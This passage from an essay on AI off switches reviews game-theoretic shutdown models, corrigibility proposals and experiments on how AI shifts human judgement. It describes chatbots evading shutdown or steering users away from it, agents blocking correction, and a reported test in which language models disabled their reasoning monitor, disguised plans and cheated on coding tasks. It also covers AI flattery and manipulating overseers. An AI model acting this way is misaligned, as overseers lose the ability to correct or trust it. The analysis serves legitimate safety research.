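The four views disagree about where the person ends and the machine begins, but on all of them it matters how well the person would decide when to use the switch. Computer scientists have built models that put a value on that decision. The models are simple, usually with one person, one machine and one choice, but they show how much of its value a working switch can lose when the machine has influenced the person holding it.

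### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot that is trying to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*, which may be positive or negative. Only the human knows *U*. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off.

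| Robot's choice | Value if the human would switch it off | Value if the human would let it act |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 0 | *U* |

Let *p*(*U*) be the chance that the human lets the robot act when the action is worth *U*. The robot's incentive to wait is then

Δ = E[*p*(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The first term is the value of waiting. The second is the value of the better of the two options that leave the human out.

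Suppose the woman's assistant has drafted a letter to her difficult colleague, and the letter is equally likely to do her 10 units of good or 8 units of harm. Sending it at once is worth 1 on average, and scrapping it is worth 0. If she can tell which kind of letter it is, waiting is worth 5, because half the time she sends a good letter and half the time she scraps a bad one. The incentive to wait is 5 − 1 = 4.

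The paper's first theorem generalises this. If the human lets every good action go ahead and stops every bad one, the robot's incentive to wait is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible. The robot can't do better by deciding alone, because such a human keeps all the gains and avoids all the losses. This holds even if the robot is fairly confident in its plan.

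Now suppose the woman decides by tossing a coin. Waiting is worth only 0.5, half the value of sending the letter at once. In general, if the chance *p* that the human lets the machine act is the same whatever *U* is, waiting is worth *p*E[*U*], which is never more than the larger of E[*U*] and 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this kind of shutdown to a lightning strike. The machine gains from waiting only if the human's choice carries information about *U*, and it can make that choice less informative without touching the switch.

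### An example with a shifted signal

The following example is an illustration, not a published result. Let *U* follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, so always running the machine and never running it are both worth 0 on average. The human sees only a signal, also normal with mean 0 and variance 1, whose correlation with *U* is *r*. The machine has shifted this signal upwards by *b* without her noticing, and she lets the machine run if the shifted signal is positive.

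She therefore lets it run whenever the original signal is above −*b*. For a given signal, the average value of *U* is *r* times the signal, and the switch is worth *r* × φ(*b*), where φ(*b*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *b*.

In a second version, *U* has mean −1, so the machine usually does harm. The human sees exactly *U* + *b*, and the value of leaving the decision to her is φ(1 − *b*) − [1 − Φ(1 − *b*)], where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

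| Mean of *U* | *r* | *b* | How often she lets it run | Value of leaving it to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.399 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.199 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 98% | 0.054 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 16% | 0.083 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 84% | −0.60 |

Halving the correlation halves the value of the switch. A shift of 2 removes more than four-fifths of that value, even though the signal still follows *U* perfectly. In this example, a well-informed person with an unnoticed bias gets less from the switch than a poorly informed but unbiased person. The biased person still stops the machine in about one case in 44, and these are the worst cases, so the switch keeps some value as protection against disasters.

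With a machine that usually does harm, the shift makes leaving the decision to her worse than never running the machine. Her average payoff is −0.60 when she decides, compared with 0 if the machine never runs and −1 if it always runs. A shift of about 0.7 is already enough to cancel out the benefit of asking her.

The damage depends on her not noticing the shift. If she knew the signal was 2 too high, she could subtract 2 and recover the full value. Experiments are needed to find out whether people notice such shifts and how large real ones are, since 2 is a large shift.

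A robot like the one in the off-switch game would have no reason to shift the signal, because its goal is what is good for her and shifting the signal would spoil its best source of information. The danger comes from machines that have a different goal, such as getting her attention, or that influence her without accounting for the effect.

### Human error and missing information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider people who make mistakes. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They model a human who errs at random, mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose belief about *U* is normal with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to wait becomes

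Δ = σ² × E[*p*′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(*C*)

Here *p*′(*U*) measures how strongly the human's choice responds to a change in *U*, and P(*C*) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is less sure what she wants and when her choices respond more to what is good for her. If she approves nearly everything, her choices barely respond to *U*, and the first term shrinks towards zero.

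Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. A robot that is less confident than its evidence justifies keeps asking when it should act, which makes it less useful. In the model, the human's choice is also the robot's only source of information about *U*. If it had another source, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

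Influence pushes a person's mistakes in one direction, so random error is a poor model of it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for this by modeling the human's reliability separately for good and bad actions. Suppose half of all actions do 1 unit of good and the other half do 10 units of harm. A timid person who stops every bad action and four-fifths of the good ones gains an average of 0.1 units per action. A trusting person who allows every good action and four-fifths of the bad ones loses an average of 3.5, although both make the wrong choice 40% of the time. A company that earns money when people use its system has a commercial reason to make them trusting.

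*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a robot that has to learn what a human wants from examples of her choices, such as which of two risottos she prefers. If she is fallible, the robot never defers to her when it is certain about her tastes, but it may defer when it is uncertain. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that used only a single best estimate of her tastes never deferred, so Benavoli and colleagues advise against building AI systems that don't measure their own uncertainty.

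They also find that a robot certain of a human's tastes will stop deferring to her, even if she is perfectly rational, when each question carries a penalty. This is a worry for consumer products because users who find questions annoying give designers a reason to build assistants that don't ask. The model assumes that the human's choices reveal tastes she already has, but a year with an assistant may have changed those tastes.

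Even a person with perfect judgement may lack information that the machine has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that helps someone delete files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

| Her system | Older code | Newer code |
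|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a rational human's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. Both do better if the assistant runs older code without asking her and waits only when the code is new, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

The obvious remedy is for the human and the assistant to share what they know. Garber and colleagues prove that if either can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely decide alone. But partial remedies can backfire, because giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange short messages, sometimes makes it best for the assistant to defer less. A chat assistant can't tell its user everything behind an answer, so partial remedies are usually the only ones available. An outsider might also struggle to tell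 whether an assistant that acts without asking does so for the user's sake or the company's.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

All these models assume that the robot's goal is to do what is good for the human. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, drop that assumption and ask what would keep a person safe whatever the machine's goal is. Their example is a highly capable chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It could escape shutdown by opening a new chat window after the user tells it to stop, or by steering the conversation so that she never does.

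They define three properties. Let *U* be the value to the human of what actually happens and *U*₀ the value if the system shuts down, with zero as a neutral level.

- Obedience means that the system shuts down with probability 1 whenever the human asks it to, however the request comes about. Shutdown includes any other agents the system has created.
- Vigilance means that the human asks for shutdown whenever E[*U*] is less than E[*U*₀], given what she can observe and how the system really behaves.
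- Caution means that E[*U*₀] is at least zero, so the human can shut the system down without ending up, on average, below the neutral level.

The third property is needed because a system could obey every request and never mislead anyone, yet make itself so indispensable that a sensible person would not dare to stop it. This may happen when people come to depend on AI.

Together, the three properties guarantee that the human does no worse than the neutral level on average. For some of the observations she might make, continuing is worse than stopping, so a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient system stops, which gives her *U*₀. For the rest, continuing is at least as good as stopping. On average, she therefore gets at least E[*U*₀], which caution ensures is not negative.

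Influence does its damage by making the holder less vigilant. The poorly informed person in the illustration, with a correlation of 0.5 and no shift, is fully vigilant because she stops the machine whenever her evidence, correctly interpreted, is against it. The person with the shifted signal fails to be vigilant in almost half of all cases, those in which *U* lies between −2 and 0, even though her machine always obeys her and stopping it is no burden to her.

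Carey and Everitt consider another kind of system, which shuts down when it should without waiting for the user to ask. One version of the chatbot manipulates the user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what she really values, and does the opposite of what she said. She gets the outcome she would have wanted, but if she simply wants it to obey her, she is worse off than if it had shut down. Carey and Everitt show that the system's obedience and the user's vigilance protect her through such changes of mind, provided the change does not make her less vigilant. She does not get this protection from a system that merely guesses her values correctly.

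Their guarantee still allows manipulation. A system that meets all three conditions can't use threats, lies or silence to avoid shutdown, but it may influence the person's mood, her preferences or her instructions about anything else, as long as it does enough good to be worth keeping. In their example, it cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. An assistant might similarly save the woman an hour a day while gradually changing how she sees her colleagues. If the saved hour is worth more to her than the harm, a vigilant user keeps the assistant, which is a success under the model.

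These properties are also hard to build into a system. Vigilance and caution depend on what is truly good for the human, and designers who could write that down would need an off switch much less. Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that argue for and against a plan, tools that look for deception inside a model, and a preference for actions with small or reversible effects. They don't claim that any of these guarantees vigilance.

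### When the machine changes what people want

Vigilance also assumes that the human's interests provide a fixed standard. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study systems that can change that standard. In their model, a person's mental state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, can change from one step to the next, partly because of what the AI does. Each state has its own way of scoring the AI's actions.

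Their main example is Bob, who does not want his AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure scores −100 by Bob's original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. Over any period longer than two steps, the gains outweigh the initial loss, so the best policy for a system that maximizes his total satisfaction is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks have roughly this objective.

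An off switch does not settle whether the system has served Bob well, because he would press it before his preferences changed but not afterwards. With his new preferences, he would consider himself fully vigilant even though he has stopped paying attention by his old standards.

We can't assume that the original Bob is the real one. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers also fit a story in which the influence looks welcome. Suppose Bob is a heavy drinker who resents any encouragement to stop and is grateful for it once he is sober. The mathematics could be identical, so we can't use it to decide whether to listen to Bob as he was before the influence or after it.

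They compare eight definitions of what it would mean for an AI to serve a person whose preferences change:

| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Those she ends up with | The AI may influence her freely, since her earlier objections don't count |
| Those she started with | She can't change her mind, and the AI may still push her away from them |
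| Those she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
| Hers at each moment, but the AI must leave her preferences to develop as they would have without it | Often the AI can do almost nothing |
| Hers at the present moment, with no thought for later | The AI is less capable, and quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still push her away from it |
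| All those she might come to have, each of which must favour the AI's conduct over its doing nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

Under the third definition, an AI that serves only her first preferences could act against what she later wants, even though it seems to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write, and he becomes a poet but finds that he hates it. The AI keeps him at it anyway, because being a poet is what he originally wanted.

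The last definition, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, lets an AI influence someone only when every version of that person would at least accept the result. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because anything else that pleases one version of Bob displeases the other. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight definitions either permits unwanted influence or is too risk-averse.

These toy examples prove that each definition can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people. The model also can't directly express a person's wishes about their own future wishes, such as "don't let me become a conspiracy theorist", and adding these might help with cases like Bob's. On the other hand, Carroll and colleagues assume that the designers know every preference a person might have and how each one changes, so the problem should be harder in practice than in their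 theory. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often do an acceptable job of helping friends whose wishes are changing, without any theory of how to do it.

### Goals that accept correction

Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it. Carey and Everitt report that Nate Soares and colleagues set out the requirements for such a system in 2015. It must tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers, and must repair or report its broken safety measures. It must also preserve people's ability to correct both it and any new agents it creates.

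An early proposal, called utility indifference, adjusts the system's utility function to offset what it would lose by shutting down, so that it gains nothing by preventing or provoking a shutdown request. This removes one motive for manipulation but gives the system no reason to keep people well informed.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to modify nearly any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts correction. In the simplest example, an agent on a grid is trying to reach a target. It must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere on the grid prevents such requests. By default, the agent walks straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If its designers forbid refusal, it detours to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it returns to the tile to trigger more requests.

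In Hudson's method, the designers first let the agent refuse any correction without penalty, which makes detours to the button pointless. They then score each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused all corrections, whether or not it does. Finally, they add a small bonus for accepting corrections. The agent considers only this immediate score, so it walks straight to the target and shuts down if asked. Hudson proves that it performs as well as the original agent until a correction arrives.

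Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in their instructions. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a second model monitored their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When the instructions said they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. With the new goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to almost nothing, but the models still cheated 92% of the time.

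The method is promising for shutdown requests that a person has decided to make, but it does less to protect the decision itself. Hudson notes that the method does not strictly discourage an agent from preventing correction in ways that don't require giving anything up. Influence in conversation may be one of them, since a chat assistant has to reply anyway and may lose nothing by making the reply flattering. An agent may also prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect. And because the method keeps the original goal, a chatbot built to hold people's attention would accept shutdown but go on making itself hard to leave. Hudson answers that designers can write vigilance and caution into the original goal, but this brings back the difficulty of specifying them.

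*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) addresses part of what the person hears from the machine. It gives the agent five separate aims in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the switch, telling the truth, keeping its impact low and, last, doing its task. No amount of success at the task can make up for a lie. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of Garber and colleagues' game, and that over many rounds the chance of a violation stays within a limit even if the agent has learned the aims imperfectly. If an attacker can modify the agent, though, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever break the rules.

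Putting truth above the task would rule out many kinds of manipulation, but it might not have changed the answer the woman received when she asked whether she relied on her assistant too much. That answer was sensible and perhaps entirely true, but the assistant chose which true things to mention.

### Influencing the few who hold the switch

In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Kingsley Clark (2026), not the philosopher Andy Clark, argues that even a system that genuinely aims at human welfare needs an off switch. For an agent with a settled goal, he says, people's power to override it is a constant drawback, because they may stop it before it finishes. By "settled" he means that the agent expects to learn nothing from being overruled and does not expect its overseers to catch its mistakes. The agent can respond by complying, by making itself indispensable, by influencing the people who might intervene,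 or by removing them.

A machine that aims to promote human welfare would defeat its goal by killing everyone, but not by influencing its overseers, because influence can make them less likely to intervene and need not hurt anyone. Aaron Clark adds that the overseers are usually few. If 1,000 people hold the veto over a system that serves 8 billion, they are one eight-millionth of the population. Even if losing their independence makes them worse off, total human welfare barely changes.

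Some theories of welfare avoid this result. If it is bad for everyone to live under a system that nobody can effectively overrule, capturing the overseers harms all 8 billion people. A rule that forbids manipulation outright also avoids it, because the agent then can't weigh the harm against other benefits. The population argument has less force for a personal assistant, because the woman both holds the switch and receives the benefits. Any loss of independence counts in full if the system's measure of her welfare includes her independence. If it includes only her comfort, nothing counts against influencing her.

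The argument shows the direction of an incentive but not its strength. Aaron Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how many AI systems have settled goals. The incentive also weakens as the influence succeeds, because an agent gains little by influencing people who already rarely intervene.

The argument does not cover some kinds of agents, such as those with incomplete preferences. For some pairs of outcomes, such an agent neither prefers one to the other nor counts them as equally good. Hudson describes a version by Elliott Thornley in which the agent compares only futures of the same length, so it has no reason to give anything up to avoid shutdown and gain a longer future. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for both incomplete preferences and uncertainty, and for systems that neither block nor force the use of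 their off switch.

The other way is to build agents that are unsure of their goals or expect to make mistakes, like the robot in the off-switch game. Such an agent has a reason to leave its overseers' judgement alone, because overseers it has influenced will catch fewer of its errors. This reason does not weaken with the number of overseers.

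## Whether people notice when AI steers their judgement

In the off-switch example, the shifted signal caused harm only because the person did not notice the shift. Several experiments have tested how AI influences real people. The useful questions about each are whether the AI changed people's judgement, whether they noticed, and whether a warning or removing the AI undid the change. Researchers have learned much more about these changes than about how to undo them.

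### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such puzzles in a university laboratory. A third of them worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot as much as they liked on each question. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It explained both kinds of answer briefly and confidently.

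People who had the chatbot opened it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. The second figure exaggerates how often the chatbot changed people's answers, because many would have given the same wrong answer without it. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives a better measure. People working alone got 46% of the questions right. People with the chatbot got 71% right when its answers were correct and 32% when they were wrong, so having a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. If the chatbot affected only the people who opened it, the drop for them was about 27 points.

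Shaw and Nave use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's answer as one's own judgement without checking it. They contrast it with offloading, in which a person hands over a limited task, such as a sum, but stays in charge of the reasoning. In their data from 1,372 people, they recorded surrender on 73% of the questions for which someone consulted a faulty chatbot. But they counted anyone who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered and did not observe whether people checked it, so the figure would also include someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing.

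People with access to the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone. Those who saw more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. Some of the extra confidence was justified. Although the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people who could use it got about 51% of the questions right overall, 5 points more than people without it. On these figures, the chatbot would improve the average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. The woman's assistant is probably right far more often than that, so trusting it may be a good policy overall. But she needs an off switch mainly for when it is wrong, and people in the experiment were bad at spotting those cases.

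In a second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second limit on each question lowered scores, but the pattern remained. In a third, with 450 people, half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group.

This suggests that money and feedback make people more careful, but it is less clear that they reduce the harm a faulty chatbot does. Each participant also answered one question without the chatbot. The rewarded group got 64% of these right, and the unrewarded group got 42%. With a faulty chatbot, the rewarded group scored 46%, 19 points lower than without it, and the unrewarded group scored 31%, 12 points lower. The difference between these losses could be due to chance, because each baseline rests on a single question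 per person. But there is no sign that money and feedback reduced the loss, and they seem to have made people better at the puzzles in general.

Some people hardly deferred to the AI. Those who opened the chat at most once did about as well as people without it. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, and people who enjoyed hard thinking or scored well on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

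People who admit they don't know something have a reason to look further. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to say they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they earn money for accuracy. The AI in that study was almost always wrong, so the effect may differ with an assistant that is usually right. Higher stakes seem to make people more likely to treat the advice as one consideration among others.

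*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) looks outside the laboratory and interprets a decline in what students learn from maths problems as large-scale cognitive surrender. The decline varied with age and supervision, which fits that reading. But this evidence is more about loss of skill than about whether the students noticed any influence on their judgement.

### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

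The woman's questions about her colleague have no correct answers to check against. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) studied a question of opinion, whether social media is good for society. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about it. Some wrote unaided, and others had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The participants then answered a survey about social media, and 500 independent judges rated the opinions in the posts.

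AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that people who wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side were twice as likely to write in agreement with it as people who wrote alone. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work that their survey answers also moved towards the assistant's side, often without their noticing its influence. They took the survey after writing, so the shift lasted at least briefly after they stopped using the assistant.

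Later work by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, makes it less likely that these people had simply let the assistant write part of the post and then given survey answers to match. The two experiments had 2,582 participants, and the first included a group who wrote without AI, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. People wrote about topics such as the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, while an assistant suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. Participants' views moved towards that side even if they used none of the suggested text, according to Scientific American. Most did not think the suggestions were biased or realise that their views had changed.

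The researchers also warned people, before or after they wrote, that the assistant was biased. Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped" and that attitudes still shifted. This is the most direct evidence on warnings, and it suggests that a label is unlikely to solve the problem.

Some kinds of warning may still work. A person who is only told to be careful doesn't learn which way her view has moved or roughly how far, and she needs to know both to correct it. Memory may also be part of the explanation. Gutoreva and colleagues discuss source monitoring, the process by which people keep track of where their information came from. A writer might accept the warning and still forget, a few minutes later, that an argument came from the assistant. If so, marking each AI suggestion in the finished text might work better than a general notice.

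Researchers told the assistants in these experiments to argue for one side, but commercial assistants can lean without any such instruction. *IssueBench* (2025) tests this with about 2.5 million realistic writing requests, made by combining 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates taken from real users' requests. On a subset of 20 issues, all the models leaned towards the same side of American politics. A user who compares two assistants might therefore mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. However, *IssueBench* measures only what models write, and a slight lean may affect readers much less than the one-sided assistants did in the experiments.

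### Small biases that grow

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) studied whether people learn an AI's bias and apply it before they see its answer. First, 50 people looked at each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people called 53% of all the sets sad. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on these judgements, and it called 65% of new sets sad.

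The network enlarged the bias because people's judgements were inconsistent. If the training answers contain little reliable information, a network can improve its predictions by favouring whichever answer is slightly more common. In an extreme test, Glickman and Sharot trained it on random answers, 53% of them "sad", and it classified every set as sad.

Another 50 people then did the task, first alone and then with the network. Alone, they called 49.9% of the sets sad. In the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their first answers became steadily more biased, and in the last block of trials 61% of them were "sad". People gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they were not simply copying it.

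People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's did not become more biased. Those answers were less biased than the network's, so this comparison alone does not show that people are more easily influenced by machines than by other people. Glickman and Sharot therefore also switched the labels. People became more biased when they saw the network's answers labelled as human or human answers labelled as AI, but in both cases less than when they saw the network's answers correctly labelled as AI. Both the content of the answers and the belief that they came from an AI seem to affect how biased people become.

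A second experiment measured awareness directly. Its 120 participants estimated the percentage of moving dots on a screen that were travelling to the right, working with three algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one was about 25 points too high on average, and one made large random errors. With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. People noticed that they were being influenced, but they underestimated the influence that made their estimates worse. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally by Glickman and Sharot's measures.

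These results also give some idea of how large real shifts are. Calling 61% of the faces sad instead of 50% corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 on the scale used in the off-switch example. This shift removes only about 4% of the switch's value, or about a sixth if the machine usually does harm. Judging faces is very different from judging an assistant, and people's answers were still becoming more biased when the experiment ended. Even so, the results give no reason to assume that a few hours with a biased AI makes a person's judgement useless.

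The last experiment used a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced White men 85% of the time. Participants chose which of six faces of different races and sexes was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked a White man in 32% of trials before seeing the generated pictures and in 38% afterwards. A control group who saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

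Glickman and Sharot did not test whether warnings help, and they say that nobody yet knows how long the effects last. AI does not always strengthen a prejudice. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports that stereotypes can reverse as well as grow.

### Conversations outside the laboratory

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of weakened judgement in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used language models to rate each conversation so that nobody had to read it. A conversation counted as potentially disempowering if it might leave the user with false beliefs, if she was handing moral judgements to the AI, or if she was letting the AI make decisions that ought to reflect her own values.

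Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, made up 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would still have about 76,000 such cases a day. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

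In one group of conversations, users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. Some users sent these messages and immediately regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". In other conversations, Claude told users that their partner was toxic or that they should leave the relationship. Users had usually asked for these verdicts and seldom argued with them, so they had invited much of this steering.

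In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief, but those in which the user had acted against their own values were rated well below average. The low ratings partly reflect the method, since Sharma and colleagues often identified such actions by the user's expressions of regret. The high ratings for false beliefs suggest that these users did not know they had been misled, since someone who knew would be unlikely to give a thumbs-up.

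Flattery may explain some of this. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that flattery from AI systems makes people less willing to take responsibility and repair a quarrel, and increases their trust in the AI. If the woman's assistant takes her side against her colleague, she may think better of the assistant and be less ready to make peace.

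The figures from the Claude conversations cover only one company's product, and Sharma and colleagues could not follow a user from one conversation to the next. They found no confirmed case of a user making a moral judgement against her own values. But they could confirm a case only if the user realised it and said so in the same conversation, so they could not have counted anyone who never noticed.

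The ratings are also uncertain. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but there were only four levels. If all levels were equally common, random guesses would fall within one level 62.5% of the time. The problem occurs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, so wrongly flagging even a small share of conversations could distort the measured rate. The ratings are better for showing where the problem is concentrated than for measuring exactly how common it is.

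The share of worrying conversations in the rated sample rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models had changed, users had become more willing to confide in them, or different people had started giving ratings.

### Influence and manipulation

An assistant can change someone's mind without doing anything wrong. In the dot experiment, the accurate algorithm changed people's judgement as much as the biased one did, but it left them better off. Sharma and colleagues likewise do not treat deferring to someone as a harm in itself. A patient who relies on a doctor can be misled, but whether that reliance harms her depends on whether the doctor acts in her interest.

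Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might tell her, falsely, that the area is scrubland. It might get the facts right but pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife, against her own beliefs. Or it might write a public comment for her that doesn't express her view. In each case she is worse off by her own standards, whether or not anyone meant to mislead her.

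Manipulation usually also involves someone who steers another person for a purpose, by means that would work less well if that person understood them. In Science News, Naaman called the effect of biased writing assistants "the subtlest of manipulations". That fairly describes an assistant that somebody has secretly set up to argue for one side. But a commercial assistant may lean one way because of its training data, without anyone choosing it. Its users may change their views just as much, but it seems odd to say that anyone has manipulated them. "Manipulation" fits much better if the company discovers the lean and keeps it because it is profitable.

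The people who received warnings are a harder case, because they knew the assistant was biased, and so weren't deceived about that, but their views still shifted. Advertising works similarly, since people know its purpose and are still influenced by it. On this evidence, telling users that an assistant may be biased makes its influence more honest but no weaker.

One way to tell good influence from bad is to ask whether the person would still accept the change if she saw how it had come about. This test is easy to apply to a puzzle, because anyone who sees the correct working will give up the wrong answer. It is harder to apply to a question like the death penalty, where someone may have changed her mind because the assistant showed her a good argument. One way to check is to compare people whose assistants take opposite sides, as in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, where some participants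 had an assistant that praised social media and others had one that criticised it. If people move towards whichever side their assistant takes, the strength of the arguments cannot be the whole explanation. A user can try something similar by asking for the best case against the advice she has received.

### What a longer study would add

Most of these experiments probably took less than an hour, while the woman in the example has used her assistant for a year.

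| Study | Exposure to the AI | Did people notice? | Did anything undo the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | Seven puzzles | They became more confident | Pay and feedback doubled the rejection of wrong answers |
| Jakesch and colleagues | One short post | Often not | No test |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | A short writing task | Mostly not | Warnings failed |
| Glickman and Sharot | Up to 300 judgements | They underestimated the biased algorithm | No test |
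| Sharma and colleagues | Single conversations | Some expressed regret | No test |

Researchers in short experiments decide at random who gets which AI, so they can be fairly sure that the AI caused the difference between groups. But these experiments are too brief to show whether a small effect builds up over months or fades as people get to know the assistant. The growing bias in the face experiment suggests that it may build up. But Shaw and Nave cite earlier research in which people often used an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, though this helps only with mistakes people notice.

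These experiments also begin when the AI shows people something, so they cannot detect the earlier filtering that worries the System 0 researchers.

A better study would follow people for a year or more. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to use an assistant continuously, with regular months off, or not at all. Everyone would solve problems and give opinions without AI at the start, at the end of each period and several weeks later. If people's judgement returned to its earlier state within days of stopping, they had mainly been relying on the assistant's current output. If the change was still there a month later, they had learned to judge differently. The group without an assistant would show how much people's views change in a year anyway.

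To measure awareness, the researchers could ask people to guess how far their views had moved, and in which direction, before showing them their earlier answers. They could also ask people in every period, with or without the AI, whether they wanted to keep the assistant. If people regularly wanted to keep it while using it but wanted to give it up after a month without it, that would be direct evidence that the assistant affects decisions about its own off switch. It would not prove that the later answer was wiser, since someone who has gone a month without the assistant may have forgotten how much it helped.

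Such a study would be hard to run. Few people who rely on an assistant would agree to go without it for a month, and those who did might be unusually independent. The assistant might also change during the study. *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that people outside the major providers can see little of how companies configure their assistants or how often they change them. If a provider made its assistant more soothing in the sixth month, researchers might mistake the effect for a result of long use. They could avoid this by running a fixed model on their own computers, but volunteers might then go back to the commercial product.

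## Whether people can switch off AI they have come to depend on

Someone may understand exactly how an AI system influences her and still leave it running because she would lose too much by switching it off. She may work less well without it, or find that she can no longer do what she could do before she had it. Losing it may upset her, as losing an implant upset Rita Leggett. Rivals who keep their own AI running may also overtake her.

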